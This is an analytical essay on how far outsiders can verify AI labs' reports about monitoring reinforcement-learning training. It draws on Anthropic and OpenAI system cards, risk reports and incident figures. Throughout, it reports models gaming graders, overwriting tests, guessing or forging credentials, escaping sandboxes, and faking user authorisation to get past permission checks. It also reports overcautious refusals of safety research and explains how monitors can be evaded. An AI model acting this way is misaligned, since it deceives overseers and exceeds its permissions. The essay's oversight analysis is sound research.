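# How Much Outsiders Can Verify About an AI Lab's Monitoring of Training

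## What monitoring of training is and what outsiders get to see

AI companies, usually called labs, train large language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Later stages turn it into an assistant that can answer questions, write code and work through long tasks with software tools. Much of this later work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. RL has a well-known weakness called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task. Labs therefore watch what their models do during training, mostly with the help of other models, and publish some of what they find.

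Labs base safety arguments on these findings. In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It rated its training process a "moderately strong" protection, and the first reason it gave was its belief that its monitoring gives "reasonably good observability into the worst behaviors" during training. Readers outside Anthropic can see this claim but only a little of the evidence behind it.

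### The training loop

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems.

The model reads a problem and writes a program to solve it, and each such attempt is called an episode. The episode is then scored by a grader, which here is ordinary code that runs unit tests (short checks that the program gives the right outputs). It awards 3.0 points for passing them and 0.5 for code that compiles. The model attempts each problem 16 times. The training algorithm compares the 16 scores and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The cycle runs 400 times, with a new batch of problems each time. The problem, its tools and its scoring rule are together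 called an environment.

This environment contains a loophole: the model can redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any program passes. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose that, of 16 attempts at one problem, two solve it, three overwrite the tests and eleven fail. Leaving the points for compiling aside, five attempts score 3.0 and eleven score 0. The algorithm gives each attempt a weight

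$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ the average of the group (here about 0.94) and $s$ its standard deviation (about 1.39). The five high scorers each get a weight of about +1.5, and the eleven failures about −0.7. The three cheating attempts push the model exactly as hard as the two real solutions, because the grader saw no difference between them. If overwriting the tests is easier than solving the problem, it will make up a growing share of the high scores, and the model will drift towards it.

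At a large lab the loop is the same, but the task may be a long session with real software tools, and the grader may itself be a language model. More is also at stake than a few wasted training runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a model that staff deliberately trained on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed computer it was supposed to stay in, and attack simulated outside systems. None of Anthropic's public models tested in the same simulations misbehaved to that degree.

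### Where the monitor sits

A monitor reads the same episode as the grader, but its verdict goes to people and doesn't affect the score. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave an early public account of this arrangement. An older model, GPT-4o, read a new model's actions, outputs and chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) while the new model trained on coding tasks much like the one above. The new model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. Staff noticed both and patched the bugs that allowed them, and the rate of hacking fell.

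If a lab deducts points whenever the monitor raises a flag, without involving staff, the monitor becomes part of the grader. The model can then avoid the deduction either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor misses. Flags become rarer in both cases, so a falling flag rate no longer shows which of the two happened. When OpenAI tried this as an experiment, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating. Wong and colleagues also found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors when the monitor sets the score.

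Anthropic compares its monitoring of training to a test set, the data that machine learning researchers keep out of training so that a model's result on it is meaningful. The company says it does not train directly against the monitoring, but acknowledges that the findings shape training indirectly because staff act on them. I expect this to reduce the monitoring's independence somewhat, but much less than a penalty would, because fixing a flaw removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding the model for hiding its cheating. Over many rounds of fixes, however, the remaining flaws will tend to be the ones the monitor cannot detect.

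After security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It then put a similar classifier into its riskier RL environments, which is a borderline case between monitoring and grading. When a monitor ends an episode, the model may lose the score it was about to earn, and this could teach it to evade the monitor even if nobody calls the monitor a grader. Anthropic wrote that it had modified the RL version to avoid creating that incentive, but its post doesn't explain how.

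### Three kinds of evidence that labs report together

One chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards) contains three kinds of evidence about misbehaviour.

Training-time monitoring covers RL episodes. For the September card, automated classifiers screened episodes from every step of the training run. In a large family of coding environments, they detected the model cheating and collecting the reward in about 0.06% of episodes.

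Internal-deployment monitoring looks at what a model does when the lab's own staff use it for work. In this monitoring, Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In one case, a helper agent refused to post a code review without the user's direct order, so the model started a new helper with an instruction written as if the user had typed it. The monitored traffic includes transcripts from evaluations as well as staff use.

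Tests on the finished model put it into situations the testers chose. The main test in the card is an automated audit, in which another model invents scenarios and probes for bad behaviour. The new model did slightly worse overall on this audit than Claude Opus 5, an earlier release.

A good result in training, internal use or testing is weak evidence about the other two, because the model faces a different situation in each. In training it is scored, in internal use it receives requests from employees, and in testing it faces a scenario that it may recognise as a test. For example, monitoring of Mythos Preview's training had shown some loosely similar reward hacking, but staff could not tell how that would carry over to real use. Anthropic conceded that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first let employees use the model. The monitoring tools also differ. Anthropic's main pipeline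 for monitoring internal use does not cover RL, which has a separate one. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking the internal-use pipeline, but that exercise is no evidence about the training monitors.

OpenAI's figures should be read with similar care. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, with about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. These figures cover only models in use inside the company. For tests of a finished model, OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

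### What reaches the public and what stays inside

Outsiders get three kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report presents a lab's case for how much danger its models pose, including monitoring as part of that case. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that these come out every three to six months and go further than system cards. Alignment blog posts are less regular and often more specific. In one, OpenAI reported that over some of its RL training, models reasoned increasingly about how a task was graded or overseen.

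Outsiders also get the released model, or at least paid access to it. They can test it however they like, but they don't see the earlier versions that the lab examined during training. They often cannot read the model's full chain of thought either. Users of Mythos Preview, for example, see automatic summaries. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the company's models with three from other developers that do give full access to their reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. The paper defines monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, as a property of the monitor and the model together. An outsider who has neither the lab's monitor nor the full reasoning text is therefore poorly placed to measure it.

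The records of the monitoring itself mostly stay inside:

- **Episodes.** Anthropic logs every RL episode, which lets its staff go back and investigate. The September card shows the public shortened examples. Anthropic did publish one complete transcript after the summer's security incidents, but it came from an evaluation.
- **Environments.** After an audit, Anthropic judged that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left a way to hack open, and it withdrew them from future runs. Nobody outside can inspect those environments and say whether half is right. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, released all three of theirs, so anyone with modest computing power can repeat the training.
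- **Monitor prompts.** The September card explains in a sentence or two what the company asked a monitoring model to look for. Small changes of wording can move a borderline episode across the line, so a summary is not enough to reproduce the count.
- **Alert logs.** These would show what a monitor flagged, when, and what happened next. In a letter of 10 August about the security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had yet to release the relevant logs. Those too concerned evaluations, and the logs of training are no easier to get.
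- **Staff decisions.** In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged over 10% of its production environments as faulty. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept bad environments in use for longer. Outsiders know all this because Anthropic chose to tell them.

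Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its April report because it might help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. Technical employees can read the full text. The company has also promised it to some external reviewers and will ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

### Three questions to ask of a claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) sets out mechanisms for supporting "verifiable claims" about AI. Whether a claim about monitoring is verifiable depends on whether it is stated precisely, whether there is evidence for it, and whether someone outside the lab could show it to be false.

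Labs' claims about monitoring are often less precise than they sound. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including chains of thought, among the steps it took to secure "internal development and deployment". It is unclear from this phrase whether "development" includes every RL episode, or whether a monitor reads each trajectory as it happens or only later. Exact numbers can be just as vague. After Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar had to ask in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation that figure covered. Labs sometimes clarify a claim themselves. Three days after publishing the April risk report, Anthropic amended it to make clear that staff had stress-tested "one key component" of the system that monitors RL, not the full system.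 An outsider probably could not have discovered this independently.

The strength of the evidence can vary a good deal even within a single report. In April, Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks that it had chosen itself. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that staff would have rated the problem severe. Anthropic wrote that it had not quantified the effectiveness of its other safeguard, a check of environments before training starts. It could say only that the check had found many faults and missed some.

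The last question is the hardest for claims about training. Anthropic's statement that it does not train directly against its RL monitors is fairly precise, and a single counterexample would disprove it, but that counterexample would be in the company's training code, where outsiders can't see it. By contrast, if the claim is about how a released model behaves on a public test, anyone with access to the model can run the test and publish a contrary result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, while meaningful assurance requires independent access to what is not public.

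A lab's claim may be true even if outsiders have no way to refute it, and there are reasons to give the labs some credit. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the discarded training, the dismissed warnings and the faulty environments, though all of them reflect badly on it. Such disclosures are decent evidence that a lab is not hiding everything, but they don't show how much it might have left out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company for its August report only on the presumption that it did not silently omit the worst.

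Anthropic has tried one unusual check for omissions. It gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked whether the alignment chapter of the September card was a fair summary. In its published review, the model judged the chapter accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". One was that the chapter described one incident from external testing in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and considered both less concerning. The check is weak assurance because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, working from Anthropic's prompt. But the model could compare the public text with internal discussions, which outside readers cannot do.

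## What the labs publish about how they monitor training

The fullest public account of how a lab monitors training is section 5.2 of the *Alignment Risk Update* that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The section is about six pages long. Anthropic put most of the results in the model's system card, published the same day, and a post from the end of August describes some of what was going wrong at the time.

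Anthropic lists five ways a model could become misaligned (inclined to act against its developer's intentions) and expects only two to leave visible signs in the later stages of training. In one, training directly rewards a bad behaviour, as when a model learns to cheat on tests and then also cheats when working for users. In the other, training rewards some minor misbehaviour and the model generalises from it to something worse. The remaining three are habits left over from pretraining, bad lessons learned from data in which each item looks harmless, and deliberate concealment by the model. Anthropic believes habits from pretraining are the root cause of the blackmail that Claude models have sometimes attempted in evaluations, so even perfect monitoring of every RL episode could have missed that problem.

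### Checking environments before training

Before training, Anthropic reviews its environments for reward hacks and for prompts whose instructions differ from what the grader rewards. It also ran a separate check for environments that might teach a model to seek power. This check looked at whether an environment encourages the model to pursue real-world goals beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment scored highly on this check, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

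Anthropic has not quantified how effective the main review is, so a reader can't tell whether it catches nearly all bad environments or only half of them. Section 5.2 does not give the number of environments, the share that failed, or who or what does the reviewing. Some of this may have been redacted. Four notes in the section mark text that Anthropic cut to protect its intellectual property, and two of them are in the short part on environment review.

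The August post contains a lot of information that readers in April did not have. Anthropic had been building tools to monitor RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of all environments, before and during training runs. By spring 2026, however, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to make a decision about each flagged environment, and staff could not filter or fix hacks and misconfigurations as quickly as they appeared.

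So the review was falling behind at about the time Anthropic cited it in the update as an extra layer of protection. In the update's introduction, Anthropic mentions errors in training and monitoring and concedes that the standard of rigour would be too low for more capable models. But section 5.2 does not mention a backlog, and a reader could not have inferred one from the statement that the review had found and fixed many problems. During the freeze that followed, Anthropic rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it again before re-entering training, but it has not published the criteria for passing.

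### Reading episodes during RL

Section 5.2 confirms that Anthropic monitors RL episodes, but the system card contains most of the description of how. In the card, Anthropic says it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, summarised each transcript recursively, first summarising parts of it and then summarising those summaries. It then rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

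Rating summaries is a sensible way to get through a huge amount of text, but any detail the summary leaves out can't affect the rating. If a hack depends on one odd command in a session of several hours, a summary might omit that command. Anthropic tested a key component of its RL monitoring on known hacks, but the update does not make clear whether that test included the summarising step.

The findings are specific, and several are unflattering. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, where it could download data that let it skip the assigned work. When blocked, it sometimes reached a command line from a graphical interface that was supposed to prevent this, or recovered information that had been deliberately hidden from it. It also invented missing input data, cited sources it had not consulted, and in some episodes retried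 a failed action hundreds of times. Anthropic saw no clear instance of deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, on a large set of RL transcripts. In a small number of training episodes, it found evidence that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work without writing this in its chain of thought. In one case, the hidden reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. A monitor that reads only text would probably have missed this, so the published counts from the text-reading monitor can't be taken as complete.

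The largest gap is in how much of training was monitored. Anthropic says it automatically screened "a significant fraction" of its RL transcripts, but gives neither the fraction nor the total number of episodes. A sample of 300,000 transcripts would be 30% of a run with a million episodes but 0.3% of a run with 100 million. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of alerts. According to the update, a hack detected often enough would count as a "severe issue", which implies a rating scale with a threshold, but Anthropic publishes neither.

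The alignment assessment drew on many hundreds of hours of expert time, and experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand. These are the closest thing to staffing figures, but they cover the whole assessment, including tests of the finished model. There is no separate figure for training.

The passage on RL monitoring has no redaction note. The figures it lacks are probably missing from the internal version too, so an outside reviewer who received the unredacted text would have to ask for them separately.

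### Filtering other training data

Besides RL, training after pretraining includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example transcripts instead of earning a score. Anthropic writes that it uses the same monitoring tools to filter SFT data, but it gives few other details. It does not disclose how many examples the filter removes, what content the filter rejects, or whether a person checks the rejections.

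Some of these examples came from earlier models, and some of the filters applied to the examples could read the chain of thought. Anthropic lists this as one of two exceptions to its rule against training on chains of thought. The other is a technical error that exposed chains of thought to graders in about 8% of RL episodes.

Anthropic also tries to keep public tests out of the training data, because a model that has seen a test can score well without having the quality the test measures. It does this with canary strings, unique pieces of text that test makers include so that developers can find and remove copies. A redaction note follows this claim.

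Later evidence suggests that exclusion of this kind is less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, much as it did for the September system card. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's published review noted that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. This may not be the mechanism in the April update. The model also considered one incident among the most informative and objected that Anthropic had redacted it in full. Outsiders know that this incident exists and roughly how important one reviewer thought it was, but they cannot judge whether the redaction was reasonable.

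### Acting on what the monitors find

Anthropic describes how it responds to findings in more detail than any other stage, at least in principle. For simple faults, such as refusing too many harmless requests, Anthropic considers it reasonable to add training data that teaches the right behaviour. When monitoring reveals a reward hack, staff are supposed to find and patch the underlying flaw in the environment or its scoring. Anthropic investigates subtler problems for longer and applies a fix only once it is confident that it understands the cause. Fixing the blackmail behaviour took several months.

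In one such investigation, Anthropic staff looked into why Claude had started to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. They traced the problem to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which had made the model overly cautious about prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Anthropic also says that its models sometimes leak evidence of wrongdoing without being asked. It has deliberately not tried to train this away because it has not done the investigation that a principled fix would require.

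For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added several RL environments that tempt the model to exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts, and penalise it for doing so. Some episodes start after the misbehaviour has happened, and the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. None of the environments rewards the model for completing the task. This is a good design choice, because a model that gets no reward for finishing has no incentive to find a way of misbehaving that is harder to detect.

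Early use of the model by staff prompted these additions, though. Anthropic writes that the most concerning behaviours of that period came from internal use in complex settings, not from its evaluations.

Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training is a better example of monitoring that led to action. According to the August post, staff had seen that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. Staff went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

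Anthropic does not say which monitor detected the habits, who decided to discard the work, or how long the decision took. The rollback discarded three days of training, so if the saved copy was free of the habits, staff noticed them within about three days of their appearance. This is the closest the published material comes to a response time for training.

Other problems may not surface as quickly. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest of Anthropic's security incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review of evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents took place in evaluations, where Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. No published figure shows whether the February case was typical for training.

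Staffing is just as unclear at this stage. In the August post, Anthropic reports that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The post does not give the number of people who decide whether a flagged environment is really faulty, even though Anthropic identifies those decisions as a point where its process failed.

### Keeping the monitors out of the score

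According to the update, Anthropic treats its monitors and audits as a held-out test set and develops fixes without using them. When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the monitor or audit that revealed the problem. If the monitors later show an improvement, it is more likely to be real because nobody tuned the fix to produce it.

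The approach is sound, but it depends on discipline that outsiders can't observe. Anthropic notes that adjusting frequently in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. The update does not disclose how many rounds of fixes Mythos Preview went through, or whether staff ever looked at the monitors between attempts.

Two statements in section 5.2 are also in tension. Anthropic writes that it does not "directly train against" any of its RL monitors, but two pages earlier it writes that it uses the same monitoring tools to filter examples for SFT. A model trained on filtered examples imitates only those that passed the filter, so the tools do shape the model to some extent. The effect should be far weaker than that of a penalty in RL, which rewards whatever escapes the monitor. The tools may also run with different instructions when filtering than when monitoring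 RL. Still, monitoring is less separate from training than the later statement suggests, and how much this matters depends on how many examples the filter removes.

### What the September system card added

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on training data that is more concrete than anything in the April update. It first covers grader awareness, which is when a model reasons about the grader or reward used to judge its work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 full RL transcripts and a description of grader awareness, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each transcript showed it. Transcripts whose prompts described the grading did not count, because awareness is expected there.

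At the start of RL, most coding episodes longer than the median for their category were grader-aware, and the rates stayed fairly constant through training. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on tasks from 16 coding environments chosen for their high rates of grader awareness, and the two models had similar rates. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there, because a model that thinks about what its alignment graders want may behave well only for them.

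The company does not think that most of the flagged episodes involve gaming the grader, and a model can reason about how its code will be tested without doing anything wrong. But if a model often reasons about its grader during training, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves when there is no grader. The measure also covers only what the model writes down.

The second topic is a flaw in environments where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. A small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt did not include a username or password. The model could score well only by getting past the screen, so training rewarded it for guessing common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to bypass the login.

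Anthropic then built an evaluation from computer-use environments that had not shown this flaw in training, to see whether the behavior had spread. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the login in 100% of attempts. In around 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks of the machine it was working on. Further audits of the computer-use tasks found other rewarded hacks, such as searching for files containing the answers. On new tasks designed to test for these, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time.

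It is not entirely clear what caught the problem. Anthropic credits manual review relatively early in the run in the main text, but online monitoring in the chart's caption. Both could be true if a person was following up on an automated flag. But Anthropic also says its classifiers struggle in this setting, because a realistic computer offers many ways to do things and it is often unclear which of them count as hacks. If a person reading transcripts found a problem the classifiers had missed, outsiders would have reason to ask how many transcripts people read.

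The card gives more detail on why the review before training failed. Anthropic had tested these environments with older models that were too weak to find some of the hacks. It later improved its testing but did not retest the older environments. This explanation partly makes up for the figure missing from the April update, because it identifies a general weakness. A review that relies on today's models will tend to miss hacks that only the next model can find. Anthropic says it has since found that letting the weaker models work on each environment for much longer, with better instructions, partly fixes this.

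Outsiders with access to the model can check whether it guesses credentials by giving it a computer with a login screen and withholding the password. It is harder to test whether this run's faulty environments caused the behaviour, because all the production models in the evaluation guessed credentials, including models from earlier training runs. Those runs may have contained the same environments, or the behaviour may have another cause. Only the training records could show which. The repairs apply to future runs, and the released model still guesses credentials.

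### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI claims broader coverage than Anthropic but gives less detail about the results. The GPT-6 Astra system card mostly clarifies what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) means by "universal monitoring". In the card, OpenAI writes that it used to monitor "many" of its frontier RL runs and has now extended monitoring to all Astra traffic that involves tools, including evaluations and training runs. Elsewhere in the card, it refers to a system that monitors "all internal RL runs". Read literally, the first description is slightly narrower because it leaves out episodes in which the model has no tools, such as a maths problem that it solves by reasoning alone.

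The monitor reads the model's chain of thought as well as its actions and their results. A first layer is meant to catch as much as possible, and a second is more selective. The system then assigns each issue a priority and pages the security team about those with the highest priority. People can stop a workload. OpenAI also publishes part of its severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Level 3, for example, covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Anthropic discloses less about its own ratings. However, the counts that OpenAI reports on this scale come from simulated coding work by its staff. The card gives no alert counts, severity breakdown or response times for training.

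OpenAI does report a measure from training that is similar to Anthropic's grader awareness. It calls this verbalised metagaming, meaning reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The measure rose slightly over Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets. This rise can't be compared directly with the flat trend that Anthropic found, because OpenAI includes reasoning about monitoring and Anthropic leaves out cases where the prompt itself describes the grader. OpenAI warns that its values may not be comparable with those in its own earlier cards either.

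The most important thing OpenAI leaves out is whether a flag from its misalignment monitor can lower an episode's score, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise, but does not explain what detects them. It is also "fairly confident" that grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Neither statement settles the question. If OpenAI committed in a single sentence, as Anthropic does, to keep its monitors out of training, outsiders would at least have a definite claim to ask about.

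OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. During the pause, the company improved the isolation of its training infrastructure and expanded monitoring. It held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September. Pausing training slows development, so the pause is some evidence that the company took the problem seriously. But OpenAI does not identify the runs or say what share of its training they made up, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it paused most of its frontier training or a small part. It also does not publish the requirements that the runs had to meet before restarting.

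Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did about theirs. In the card, OpenAI also commits that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. It does not give a figure for the limit or say which measurement it would use. The card includes suitable candidates, such as a score that combines how often a monitor catches bad behaviour with how often it correctly clears good behaviour. OpenAI promised to share more in the coming months. Until it names a measure and a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the commitment, and it could set the limit after seeing the results.

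OpenAI's figures on internal coding sessions come from an earlier post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026). IT Brief UK reported that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in that post came from deliberate attacks by OpenAI's own testers, so the number of genuine cases was smaller. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others they had not. Comparing its flags with employee reports is a useful check, but it covers only misbehaviour that a person noticed. Training has no direct equivalent because an RL episode usually has no user who could report a problem.

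### Disclosures compared

The table covers the April update and system card for Mythos Preview together with the August post, the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's card and posts for GPT-6 Astra. "Silent" means that the passages on monitoring of training do not mention the item, though the lab may still do it. The table leaves out Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese labs, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

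| Item | Anthropic: Mythos Preview | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of environments before training | Described; effectiveness not quantified | Described, with reasons why it missed hacks | Silent |
| Share of RL episodes monitored | "A significant fraction"; no total | Samples from every training step; no share | All tool-using traffic, including training runs |
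| How the monitor works | A model summarises and rates transcripts; researchers read some | A model classifies transcripts; some manual review | Layered system reads reasoning and actions |
| Monitors used to filter SFT data | Yes; amount removed not given | Silent | Silent |
| Misbehaviour found in training | Rates and a list of behaviours | Rates and worked examples | Trend in reasoning about grading and monitoring |
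| Number of alerts from training | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Staff who handle alerts | Silent; expert hours given only for the whole assessment | Silent | Security team for the most urgent; no numbers |
| Time from alert to response | Silent; the February rollback gives a rough bound | Silent | Urgent alerts page staff; no times |
| Monitors kept out of the RL score | Stated | Silent | Silent |
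| Training stopped, undone or changed | Three days discarded; month-long freeze on environment changes | About half of computer-use environments withdrawn from future runs | Two-week pause in some training; some runs held longer |

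## How to read a published incident rate

The September card's figure of "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" covers several ways Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions during internal use. Anthropic lists working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also lists launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off, which happened very rarely. The figure doesn't come from training, but Anthropic has published much more about the pipeline behind it than about its RL monitors, and the same questions apply to rates from training.

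### What the figure counts

A completion is a single response from the model. An agent produces many of them on a long task, so a rate per completion can look far smaller than a rate per task. Suppose each session has 200 completions and each misbehaving session contains exactly one bad one. A rate of 0.01% per completion then means that 2% of sessions contain misbehavior. Anthropic's rates from training are per episode, so comparing the 0.06% for rewarded cheating with the 0.01% per completion doesn't show that cheating is more common in training.

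In the body of the card, Anthropic gives a separate bound for each behaviour: less than 0.01% for working around classifiers, less than 0.01% for splitting up commands to get past a broken check, and less than 0.001% for launching agents without permission checks. Together, those bounds allow a total of up to 0.021%. The "fewer than 0.01%" in the executive summary is either a tighter bound on all three combined or a loose restatement of the largest. The real figure could also be far lower, since 0.009% and 0.0001% both fit that description.

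The incident rate includes attempts as well as successes. Auto mode, a system that approves or blocks an agent's commands, stopped several of the actions described in the card. In one blocked case, the model had reworded a routine version-control command so that a malfunctioning check would not recognise it. In another case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model satisfied the check with a quotation the user had never written. Most readers would consider the second much worse, but both count equally in the rate.

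The denominator needs as much care, because it mixes staff use with evaluation transcripts in unknown proportions and Anthropic samples different kinds of traffic at very different rates. A security blogger's summary on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. One monitor covers every completion that contains reasoning from the most common agent tools. A second covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else.

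Uneven sampling can badly distort a pooled rate. In a hypothetical example, a lab has two kinds of traffic with a million completions each. It monitors 25% of the first kind and finds 10 cases in 250,000 completions. It monitors 0.2% of the second and finds 10 cases in 2,000, a rate of 0.5%. Pooling the samples gives 20 cases in 252,000 completions, or 0.008%. Scaling each sample up to its full million gives about 5,040 cases in two million completions, or 0.25%, so the pooled figure is too low by a factor of about 30. The standard remedy is to weight each sample by the traffic it represents. Anthropic doesn't mention any weighting in the card.

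### Who confirmed the cases and set their severity

Anthropic qualifies each bound in the card with "according to our automated offline pipeline", which suggests that models did the counting. In April, as Anthropic described it, the pipeline's first stage flagged about 1% of monitored traffic. A second stage removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week. The August figure was also about 50, according to rud.is. If a lab had ten million monitored completions a week, 0.01% would be 1,000 completions, far more than people could check at that pace. Anthropic doesn't publish its volume, so outsiders can't tell what share of the cases a person confirmed.

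The second stage also filters cases by severity before anyone sees them. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on. Anthropic attributes this to the second stage's emphasis on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and would have liked it to surface both incidents.

Anthropic gives no severity ratings for the internal cases in the September card, but it does explain its rating of one incident from external testing. A partner had put the model in a sandbox with access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the severity as low because the model did not hide what it did, changed nothing outside the evaluation, used no hacking techniques such as forged credentials,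 and did not appear to be looking for weaknesses. The partner called the case borderline rather than severe. Anthropic's reasons are reasonable, but they concern what the model did and seemed to intend. Anthropic acknowledges that the same flaw could in theory have let the model run arbitrary code, and a reviewer who rated incidents by what could have happened might have rated this one higher.

A score cut-off can also leave cases out of a published rate, and it is harder to notice. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, reports that a judge model scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested and gave 43% of them a 6 or higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this figure as unclear. A transcript in which the model recognised the test without acting on it would score between 2 and 5, so the 43% excludes such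 cases, and the share that includes them could be much higher.

### From flags to a true rate

Let $p$ be the true rate of a behaviour, $r$ the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless episodes it flags). The monitor flags a fraction $r$ of the bad episodes and a fraction $f$ of the others, so the flagged rate is

$$q = pr + (1-p)f$$

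and solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

When the behaviour is rare, the estimated incident rate depends almost entirely on the monitor's false-alarm rate, $f$. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of episodes and has 90% recall. If $f$ is 0.99%, the true rate is about 0.011%. If $f$ is 0.95%, the true rate is about 0.056%, five times higher. A lab would have to read a very large number of harmless episodes to measure $f$ that precisely, so raw flag counts are close to useless for estimating rare behaviour.

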